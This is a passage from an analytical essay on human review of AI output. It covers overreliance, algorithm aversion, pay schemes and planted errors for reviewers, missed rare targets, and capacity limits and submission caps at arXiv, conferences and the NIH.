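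The threefold error is large, but a smaller one could also do harm. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI succeeds half the time does worse than they would without AI if its real success rate is below about 32%.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the worker loses only time when a project fails. Without AI, about six projects fail each week. With an AI that succeeds half the time, 20 fail, even though the worker judges the AI correctly and doesn't overrely on it by the model's standard. If each failure harmed a patient, the best strategy would include more checking. The model therefore partly supports the concern about high-loss domains, even without Naito's assumption that reviewers' standards drift.

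Qi and Wang also assume that the worker's misjudgement stays the same as the AI improves. They argue that people can't fully correct such mistakes, because AI performs differently on different tasks and new models arrive within months. They cite a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers thought AI had saved them time, although they had worked 19% more slowly. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers misjudged the effect even after using the tools themselves. The quiz players, by contrast, learned quickly from clear feedback. Misjudgement may therefore last longest where people rarely find out whether the AI was right.

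Employers can make the problem worse. In the model, the firm pays for each use of AI but the worker does not, so workers start more projects and check each one less than the firm would like. This gap grows when workers overrate the AI and can shrink when they slightly underrate it. Qi and Wang cite reports that some employers judge staff by how much they use AI, which would reward the workers who overrate it.

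### Why delegation can change abruptly

People can also check too little even when they judge an AI correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI unchecked, or give it to AI and check the result. The worker has to do the checking, but the employer has more to lose from a failure.

Small differences in checking ability can cause large differences in behaviour. In the basic model, each delegated task brings the same gain or loss, so a worker who gains by delegating one task gains by delegating them all. With the paper's default values, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Suppose doing a task by hand takes the worker one unit of effort. A worker whose checking ability is 0.35 on the model's scale then does every task by hand, while a worker at 0.36 delegates them all.

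The results hardly change at that point. The worker at 0.36 catches about 35% of the AI's errors and succeeds at 74.3% of tasks, compared with 75% by hand. An employer who looked only at delegation would see it jump from no tasks to all of them, although failures rose only from 250 to 257 per 1,000 tasks.

Better AI can do more harm when the worker is worse at checking its output. For example, a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and has a checking ability of 0.15 still does everything by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating everything without checking becomes worthwhile, and failures rise from 250 to 300 per 1,000, even though nobody has misjudged the AI. The loss disappears once the AI reaches 75%, so the danger in this example is greatest while the AI is good enough for the worker to delegate to but still less reliable than the worker.

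The sudden switch depends partly on the assumption that each delegated task brings the same gain. When Huang and colleagues instead assume that each additional delegated task has greater drawbacks than the last, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes more gradual. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them end up with worse results.

Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician's diagnoses to show how to fit the model. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right without AI and 15 with it, and took about a third less time with AI. This is consistent with trading some accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases is far too small to test the model, and the researchers do not present it as a test.

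### Algorithm aversion

Many people rely on algorithms too little, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts became reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In studies that included two online field tests with over 56,000 participants, Castelo and colleagues later found that consumers discount algorithmic advice on tasks that seem subjective.

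Aversion to algorithms may be strongest where errors do the most harm. In a study by Filiz and colleagues that Qi and Wang cite, 70.8% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions, but only 50.7% did for more serious ones. If professionals behaved the same way, they would already be limiting AI where Naito thinks limits are most necessary, but they would also lose the benefit of AI wherever it was better than they were.

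People can remain reluctant to rely on an AI because those who ignore it often never learn that it was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such one-sided feedback can leave a decision-maker unsure indefinitely whether the AI is better.

Surveys suggest that reluctance is also common at work. WalkMe, a software company, reported in 2026 that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month, and another 33% had not used AI at all. These figures show that not everyone delegates to AI when it is available, but they do not measure underreliance, because bypassing a poor tool is sensible.

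Aversion and automation bias can exist in the same workplace. A doctor may refuse to use an AI tool for difficult cases but approve its routine notes without reading them. If people avoid algorithms because they have seen them make errors, they should avoid AI less as it improves and makes fewer errors. Aversion would then slow the growth of delegation without making people more careful about work they had already delegated.

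Reliance can also spread from one person to another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats overreliance as a population's shift from checking AI answers to accepting them. In the model, people respond to what others do. A team could therefore move from widespread refusal to widespread acceptance even if few of its members had tested the AI themselves. One proposed remedy is to make checking more visible.

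### An experiment that could settle it

There is fairly strong evidence that people delegate more to better AI, but weaker evidence that they also check its work too little, because most studies vary only the AI's quality or only the length of use. A better experiment would have the same people do the same kind of work for months while varying the AI's reliability.

For example, 150 reviewers could check fictional medical summaries for six months, using systems that make errors in 10%, 3% or 1% of documents. Each reviewer would use all three systems for two months each, in random order. The researchers would record how much work people delegated, how long they spent on each summary, how many errors they caught and how often they changed something correct. They would also calculate how much checking was worthwhile at each error rate, as in the example of the $4 check. If reviewers fell further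 below that level when using the more accurate systems, better AI would have caused overreliance.

Rare errors may be harder to spot even when people try just as hard, so the researchers would have to separate that effect from reliance. At the end of each two-month period, they could give every group a week of summaries with the same number of errors. If people who had used the most reliable system caught fewer errors, their habits would be the likely cause. If all the groups did equally well, Naito's claim that better AI makes people less careful would lose much of its support.

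## Does checking cost more as errors become rarer?

As an AI system becomes more reliable, even a reviewer with good habits has less reason to check its work. If the system errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. An employer who pays for correct results and can't see how hard anyone works will pay that reviewer almost as much as a careful one.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI improves, so a firm may give up on combining people and AI even where the combination would work best. According to Wharton, such a firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

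Naito also recommends limits, arguing that people can check only so much. In Bastani and Cachon's account, by contrast, people might be able to check everything, but motivating them to do it costs too much. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a similar effect in a model by Athey, where a better AI can leave a firm worse off because its staff try less hard. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, also find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more for effort.

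### Paying for correct output

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general model of the problem. In a simple version, the AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and corrects that share of the AI's errors. Effort lowers the reviewer's payoff by e²/2, so each further increase is harder than the last. The employer cannot observe e, but pays R for every correct output.

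An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is therefore:

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

e = Rp

To keep the reviewer catching half the errors, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p. The table compares this reviewer's expected pay with that of someone who approves everything.

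| AI error rate | Pay per correct output (R) | Expected pay per item, catching half of errors | Expected pay per item, approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, effort earns the reviewer an extra 0.25 per item and costs them 0.125. The rest of their pay is for output that the AI got right without help.

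This result depends on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. Otherwise the employer could pay a small fee and charge the reviewer for each missed error. At an error rate of 0.1%, with a penalty of 500 per missed error, a fee of 0.375 per item would just cover the reviewer's effort and expected penalties. But a single missed error would cancel the fees from more than 1,300 items, and few people would take such a job. Doctors and lawyers already face a milder version of this penalty, since a missed error can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of their licence. The model therefore fits people who label data for a fee per item better than it fits salaried professionals. A penalty also can't make a reviewer check more carefully if they have no time to check.

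The employer can also make checking cheaper. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, and all of its errors fall within a tenth of the cases, which staff can recognise in advance. The error rate there is 10%, so pay of 5 per correct output is enough, and nobody has to check the other cases. The average cost falls from about 50 per case to about 0.5. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that making inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the simple model, halving the cost of effort halves the required pay, but a tenfold fall in the error rate still raises it tenfold.

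### Would a cleverer pay rule help?

Yin and colleagues also consider much more flexible pay rules. Pay can depend on the whole pattern of correct and incorrect outputs, as long as one more correct output never lowers it. These rules include random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers. For their theorem, they assume that each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before and catches no more errors, and that full effort catches every error. They also assume that each extra dollar is worth no more to the reviewer than the one before.

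Under these assumptions, for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least:

C × log(1/p)

The constant C depends on the effort the employer wants. The minimum grows slowly but without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. It triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas pay per correct output rises a hundredfold. Random spot checks don't solve the problem because the AI is nearly always right on the checked items too.

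However, the proof requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could design a rule for it. Suppose the AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the employer pays only a bonus of 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that has no errors left after review. In the simple model, the reviewer would again choose to catch half of the errors. They would earn the bonus on about 61% of batches, so the employer would pay an average of 0.50 per item instead of 499.75. If the AI improved further, the employer would need larger batches to keep the pay this low.

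A batch bonus is also hard to run in practice because the employer has to find out which outputs were correct. To confirm that a batch contains no errors, somebody has to check all 1,000 outputs more carefully than the reviewer did. The bonus could work where errors soon become obvious, as when a program crashes, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors in sentinel tasks and pay reviewers for correcting them. The employer already knows the right answers to these tasks, so nobody has to check the work again.

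Let ρ be the share of items with a planted error and b the bonus for correcting one. If reviewers cannot tell which items these are, extra effort raises their expected bonus at the rate ρb, so in the simple model they choose:

e = ρb

With errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per item. The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula, so the expected bonus is the same whether the AI errs in 10% of cases or 0.1%. Effort added the same amount to the reviewer's pay in the earlier table. The employer now pays for the checking without paying for the AI's success.

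Planted errors take up review time. The clinic that can check 1,800 summaries a month would use 90 of those checks on planted errors to get a rough estimate of the share of errors its reviewers catch. If they caught half of the 90, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. With five reviewers, each would see only 18 planted errors, and the margin for each reviewer would be about 23 points, which is too wide to judge anyone on a single month.

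The evidence that the bonus works comes from simulations by Yin and colleagues, which used real survey and protein data but simulated reviewers who responded to pay as the model assumes. Even when these reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, the scheme gave more precise estimates for the same budget than methods without planted errors. The simulations do not show how a nurse or a lawyer would respond to such a bonus.

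The model also leaves out reviewers who change correct output. If the employer paid a bonus for every planted error flagged, a reviewer could collect it by flagging everything. To prevent this, the employer would have to pay only for the right correction or deduct money for false alarms.

### Can reviewers spot the planted errors?

If reviewers could recognise planted errors at a glance, they would check only the items containing them and approve the rest without checking. Partial recognition would reduce their effort on ordinary items less. Suppose reviewers believe an ordinary item has a 4% chance of containing a planted error, rather than 5%. With a bonus of 10, their effort on ordinary items falls from 0.5 to 0.4. It reaches zero only if they are certain that those items contain no planted errors.

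An employer can alter correct AI output or reuse mistakes the AI made. Altered output is easy to produce in large numbers but may look unnatural. Reused mistakes look natural, but the employer has only the ones somebody caught. If reviewers always miss a certain kind of error, it never enters the collection, so the bonus gives them no practice in finding it.

Larger errors are also easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors that shifted a rating by two points, 41% of those that shifted it by three and 55% of those that shifted it by four. An employer could therefore make its reviewers look better by planting more obvious errors. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, and in 17% of cases where the AI was right. Some evidently doubted the AI's rating but kept their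 own, so a test should record whether reviewers fix an error as well as whether they notice it.

### Planting errors where mistakes can kill

In high-loss work, a planted error could cause harm if it escaped. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this by giving old mammograms false names and numbers and keeping the results out of official records. Over nine months, they slipped 100 of these mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on one learned that it was a test case. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and none reported recognising a test case during normal work.

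An error planted in a real patient's discharge note is riskier, because the software has to restore the correct text before anyone acts on it. If the clinic's reviewers caught half of the 90 planted errors, they would approve the other 45. If 0.1% of the AI's summaries contained errors, they would also miss about one real error a month. The clinic would therefore release more planted errors than real ones if its software failed to restore just over 2% of those 45 notes. Complete fictitious cases are safer but take more work to create. If an AI agent acts as soon as someone approves a step, the software has to block the planted action itself.

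### Why people miss rare errors

Evans and colleagues planted cancers to study perception rather than to test a bonus. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

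The radiologists showed a similar pattern. In their normal work, where about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. The setting changed along with the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. If so, better incentives alone would not have led the radiologists to find all of the missed cancers.

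*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. The effect did not reliably differ for professionals. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

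People also seem more likely to miss the kinds of target they rarely see. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of medical summaries might similarly get used to finding wrong dates but still miss a rare dosing error.

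Some obvious remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. The failure of slower responses is some evidence against relying on the forced delay that Naito proposed.

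A larger group does not always help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because on many images most of the students were wrong.

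Researchers disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks and task rotation could help more than changing how much evidence people require. These studies all used images, so the effect may differ for someone comparing a written summary with a patient's record.

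### Projected guns at airports

Airports have long used something close to sentinel tasks. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags, so many airports use software that adds stored images of these weapons to the X-rays that screeners see. This is called threat image projection, and many countries require it. A screener who spots a projected threat learns immediately that it was not real.

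According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports follow EU rules that require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum. European screeners don't earn a bonus for each projected threat they find. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats.

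Some projected threats are easy to recognise as projections. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the ratings imply that 34% of the airport's projected images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. When the software placed the threat in a bag, 8% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% when it used a tray of loose items. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

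A high score on projected threats therefore does not show that screeners would find real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% detection rate come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of unrealistic images. The gap is still a good reason to test screeners with physical objects as well.

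Planted targets can help people find real ones even without a bonus. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained the letter, with feedback after each, raised detection in the original 250 without significantly increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the students benefited because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

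The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, detection of each letter improved more if it appeared more often among the planted targets. An employer that planted only wrong dates would probably do little to help reviewers find wrong doses. If the AI erred in 0.1% of cases and the employer planted errors in 5%, about 98% of the errors would be planted, so the employer's choice of errors would largely determine which errors reviewers learned to expect.

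In the new experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of all images were test items with known answers. When 20% of the test items showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Raising the share of cancerous test items to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. A reviewer of very accurate AI who raises more false alarms could change more correct answers than wrong ones.

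### When less checking is right

So far, the aim has been to keep people checking as carefully as before. But when errors become ten times rarer, each check prevents a tenth of the harm. If c is the cost of a check, d the share of errors it catches and L the loss from a missed error, a check is worthwhile only if:

p × d × L > c

The $4 check, which catches 80% of errors, pays for itself at a 1% error rate if a missed error costs more than $500. At 0.1%, the error has to cost more than $5,000.

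People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This further reduces the value of a check, but much less than rarity itself does. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, detection fell from 84% to 70% as the frequency of targets fell from 10% to 1%. With those detection rates, the loss an error must cause to justify a check would rise twelvefold, compared with tenfold from rarity alone.

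In the simple model of pay, full effort costs the reviewer 0.5 per item and catches every error. The table shows how large the loss per error must be for full checking to prevent more loss than it costs the employer.

| AI error rate | Employer pays only the cost of effort | Employer pays a bonus for planted errors | Employer pays for each correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 100 |
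| 1% | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even if the employer could buy effort at cost, the loss an error must cause to justify checking would rise tenfold for each tenfold fall in the error rate. This part of the increase occurs because checks prevent less harm when errors are rarer, not because incentives fail. Paying for correct output raises the required loss further, but planted errors remove nearly all of that additional increase, apart from the cost of creating them.

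Bastani and Cachon's paradox is therefore a serious problem only where an employer still has good reason to want careful checking. Suppose each missed error costs 50 in the model's units and the employer pays only the cost of effort. The best effort level is then 0.5 when the AI errs in 1% of cases and 0.05 when it errs in 0.1%. At the lower error rate, an employer who kept effort at 0.5 would spend 0.125 per item to prevent an average loss of 0.025.

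Reviewers' reluctance to report rare errors can be reasonable for a similar reason. Evans and colleagues call it "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening. Their radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy test cases during normal work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If the study's rates held for 10,000 women, of whom 30 had cancer, reading as they did in the laboratory would find about five more cancers and cause about 700 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for cancer, but it would not be for most errors in routine documents.

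Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare, if a missed error would cause a large enough loss. If a missed error costs $1 million, the $4 check is worthwhile until the AI errs less than once in 200,000 cases. But an employer who bears only a tenth of that loss has a reason to stop checking once the AI errs less than once in 20,000 cases. Planted errors don't solve this problem, because an employer who gains little from careful review has no reason to pay for it.

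## Does AI output outgrow the people who review it, and do caps help?

An employer willing to pay for careful checking still needs enough people to do it. Naito expects AI output to outgrow its reviewers wherever anyone can submit work. Whether this happens depends on how much work arrives, how much skilled time each item takes to review, and how many people can review it. Institutions usually publish the number of submissions, less often the number of reviewers, and hardly ever the time a review takes.

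### How much AI adds to scientific output

Science has the best records of how output has grown. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools. But Avasthi (2026) points out that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, so some of the growth comes from the expansion of AI research rather than from faster writing across all fields.

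Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They collected 2.1 million papers posted to three archives between 2018 and June 2024, and left out the core AI fields when they measured productivity. They used a detector to find signs of LLM writing in abstracts, and dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, adopters then increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% across groups of authors, and was largest for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably had the most to gain from help with English.

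These figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the month before an author's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, so it is more likely to be a month with few papers. Suppose a detector flags 15% of papers at random. In a simple model of publishing, authors produce 15% less than usual in the month before their first flag, so an author whose average output never changes seems to publish about 18% more afterwards. When Renault and colleagues flagged abstracts that contained an ordinary word, such as "data" or "paper", they found about the same rise in output as with an LLM detector.

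Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that this distortion exists but argue that it explains only part of the rise. They identified LLM adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. The same method showed no rise in data from before ChatGPT. A more cautious comparison, whose control group included people who would adopt LLMs later, showed a rise of about 7%.

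A range of 7% to 25% is therefore safer than the original one. It is still only an association, since researchers who adopt LLMs may have been about to publish more anyway, and it is based on models that are now long out of date. Nor can it fully explain arXiv's recent growth, because submissions doubled in two years, and if every author wrote 25% more, they would rise by only a quarter, once. Better models, new authors and the boom in AI research probably explain much of the rest.

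### Have reviewers kept up?

Machine learning conferences face the steepest growth. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report that NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,122 papers in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) counts 19,525 submissions in 2026 to ICLR, another large conference, and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four reviews per person. Arbuzov and colleagues expect more than 60,000 submissions for 2027. If the reviewers and the number of reviews per paper stayed the same, each person would have to write about 13 reviews.

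Gan and Gan found that ICLR's submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled because the conference began to require authors to review. The requirement did not cover area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose by only 31.9%, so the average number of submissions each handled rose from 11.6 to 14.1. At NeurIPS, the average per area chair rose from 11.2 to 13.0.

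Naito's assumption that capacity grows by a fixed amount each year therefore did not hold for ICLR's reviewers. If a conference requires every submission to supply a reviewer, its reviewer pool grows with the number of submissions and can in principle keep up with any rate of growth. The assumption may fit area chairs better, since a first-time author can write a review but can hardly settle a dispute between three experts.

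Adding reviewers may also lower their average expertise. ICLR describes qualified reviewers as scarce, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, and about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author who could review in return. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites an estimate that AI very likely wrote 21% of ICLR's reviews that year. If so, about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews may have involved little human scrutiny. The same paper surveyed software engineering researchers and found that they had heavy review loads. One respondent planned to refuse reviews in 2026 unless the paper was fascinating, so overload can also reduce reviewing capacity.

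It is less clear that growth has made decisions worse. NeurIPS twice had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers. Their lists of accepted papers overlapped by 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021, although the conference had grown several times larger in between. Committees picking a quarter of the papers at random would have overlapped by about 25%. Review was already unreliable before LLMs, and several years of rapid growth did not make it noticeably less consistent. However, both experiments predate ChatGPT, and they measured only how often committees agreed, which doesn't show whether their decisions were correct.

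### Patents, courts and software

The evidence from patent offices is more dramatic but thinner. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. But one month of data can't show whether this was a one-off batch or the compound growth that Naito's argument depends on. Japanese examiners also examine an application only if someone requests and pays for it within three years, so the surge may reach them late and much reduced.

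Patents do offer good evidence about what happens when reviewers run short of time. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Evidently the office cut the hours by more than the examiners' added experience could make up for. The finding supports Naito's view that overloaded reviewers approve too much. It shows the harm an overload would do, but it doesn't show that AI has caused one, because it comes from a change in staffing rules rather than a flood of applications.

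In the courts, the most visible sign of AI is the invented citation. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions about such citations by late 2025. This figure counts errors that somebody caught, or V × p × d in the earlier notation. It rises if lawyers file more AI-written documents or if judges and opponents get better at checking them. It does not directly measure how many hours judges spend. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute or two, whereas a long, plausible complaint with real citations could take far longer to answer and would never appear in the database.

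Software companies log their work in more detail. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, reported that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes into their code than teams with light use. The average change was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. Some of that extra review time may be waiting, because such logs generally time a change from start to finish, including the hours it spends in a queue. If twice as many changes arrive for the same reviewers, each one waits longer even if it takes no longer to read. Larger changes probably also take longer to read, which is a reason to limit their size.

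Naito's claim does not apply to work with a fixed caseload, such as hospital discharge notes. AI can even reduce the amount of reading in such work, as it did for mammograms in Sweden.

### Is each item taking longer to review?

If reviewers spent half as long on each paper, they could handle twice as many. Naito predicts that effort per item will rise instead, but also reports results for the case in which it does not.

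A finding by Kusumegi and colleagues suggests that AI output might outgrow the people who review it. Among papers without signs of AI, those in more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. The same pattern appeared in the scores that expert reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024. Reviewers and editors could once treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of care, but now they have to examine a paper's substance to judge its quality.

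*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes the opposite impression among researchers in computer architecture. In their view, weak papers used to be hard to understand even with effort, but those written with AI are easy to read and obviously shallow, so a reviewer could reject them faster. Both effects may be real. Faster rejection may be more common where AI produces the whole paper, and the opposite effect where it improves the wording of a decent study.

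Neither work timed reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns that ICLR's totals do not establish that automation caused the growth in submissions, or that any particular reviewer's load went up. A proper estimate would need records of who reviewed each submission, how long the review took, what the reviewer had to verify and what the submission was like. Conferences already run their reviews through software that could collect most of this. Until conferences collect it, the two hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues use to estimate 184,000 hours for NeurIPS in 2026 is a working assumption.

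### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv tried several restrictions before it limited numbers. Gault (2026) recounts that it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions kept growing. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what a reasonable rate is for authors who use AI.

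Submissions then rose again, to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been even higher without the cap, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

A per-person cap limits the total only if enough people would otherwise exceed it. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper a month, 4,000 submit two and 500 submit four, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two removes 1,000 papers, or 2.5%. If the number of submitters then grows by 5%, the total is 40,950, higher than before the cap. The original 34,500 people could also submit up to 69,000 papers a month under the cap.

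The cap is looser still because papers that a co-author submits do not count towards it, although rejected papers do (theHigherGeometer, 2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to submit. A lone author cannot do this, so the cap restricts a prolific individual more than a prolific laboratory.

But the total may be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. If the 1,000 papers in the example each took moderators five times as long as an ordinary paper, removing them would save about 11% of the work, not 2.5%. Changes in those delays, or in the number of support tickets, which reached almost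 9,000 for September's submissions, would be better measures of the cap's effect than October's record.

Avasthi objects to the cap on principle because she thinks it lets volunteer moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record, when AI allows a careful researcher to get from a question to a result in days. Her objection is somewhat persuasive for arXiv because its moderators do not verify results, so a weak paper that gets past them does limited harm. Naito counts peer review as high-loss work because doctors and regulators rely on published findings, but that reason applies much more to a medical journal than to an archive of unreviewed papers. In 2020, a journal paper based on unverifiable data led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial before the journal retracted it.

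### Caps at conferences and funding agencies

Conferences have set much looser caps. In 2027, ICLR will allow 20 papers per author and CVPR, a computer vision conference, will allow 25. By ICLR's count, fewer than 0.2% of its authors submitted more than 20 in the previous cycle. ICLR also limits authors who have never published at a major conference to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

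Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's rule for new authors and two stricter limits. Their model assigns each paper a quality, adds random error to every review, and matches how often the two NeurIPS committees agreed. In the table, the best papers are the top 3% of all papers written, including those the limit kept authors from submitting.

| Limit | Review hours saved | Best papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
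|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Each lead author submits only their best two | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The two rules based on past success mainly affect the newest authors, who make up about 29% of the people in the model and are as able as everyone else. These rules also do little to remove weak papers, because acceptance is partly luck and authors who have had a paper accepted are only slightly better on average than those who have not. A limit of two papers saves the most time, and the papers that authors drop are worse than the ones they keep. That difference in quality depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does, which may not hold.

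In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, introduced a similar cap of six applications a year for each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It did so after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. The rule is harder to evade than arXiv's because an application counts toward the limit of every leader it names, not just the person who submits it. A laboratory could name a junior colleague instead, but that colleague would have to run the project and would use up one of their own six applications. The NIH acknowledged that few people submit more than six, so the cap will do little about ordinary scientists who each go from two applications a year to four.

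### The patent rule that never took effect

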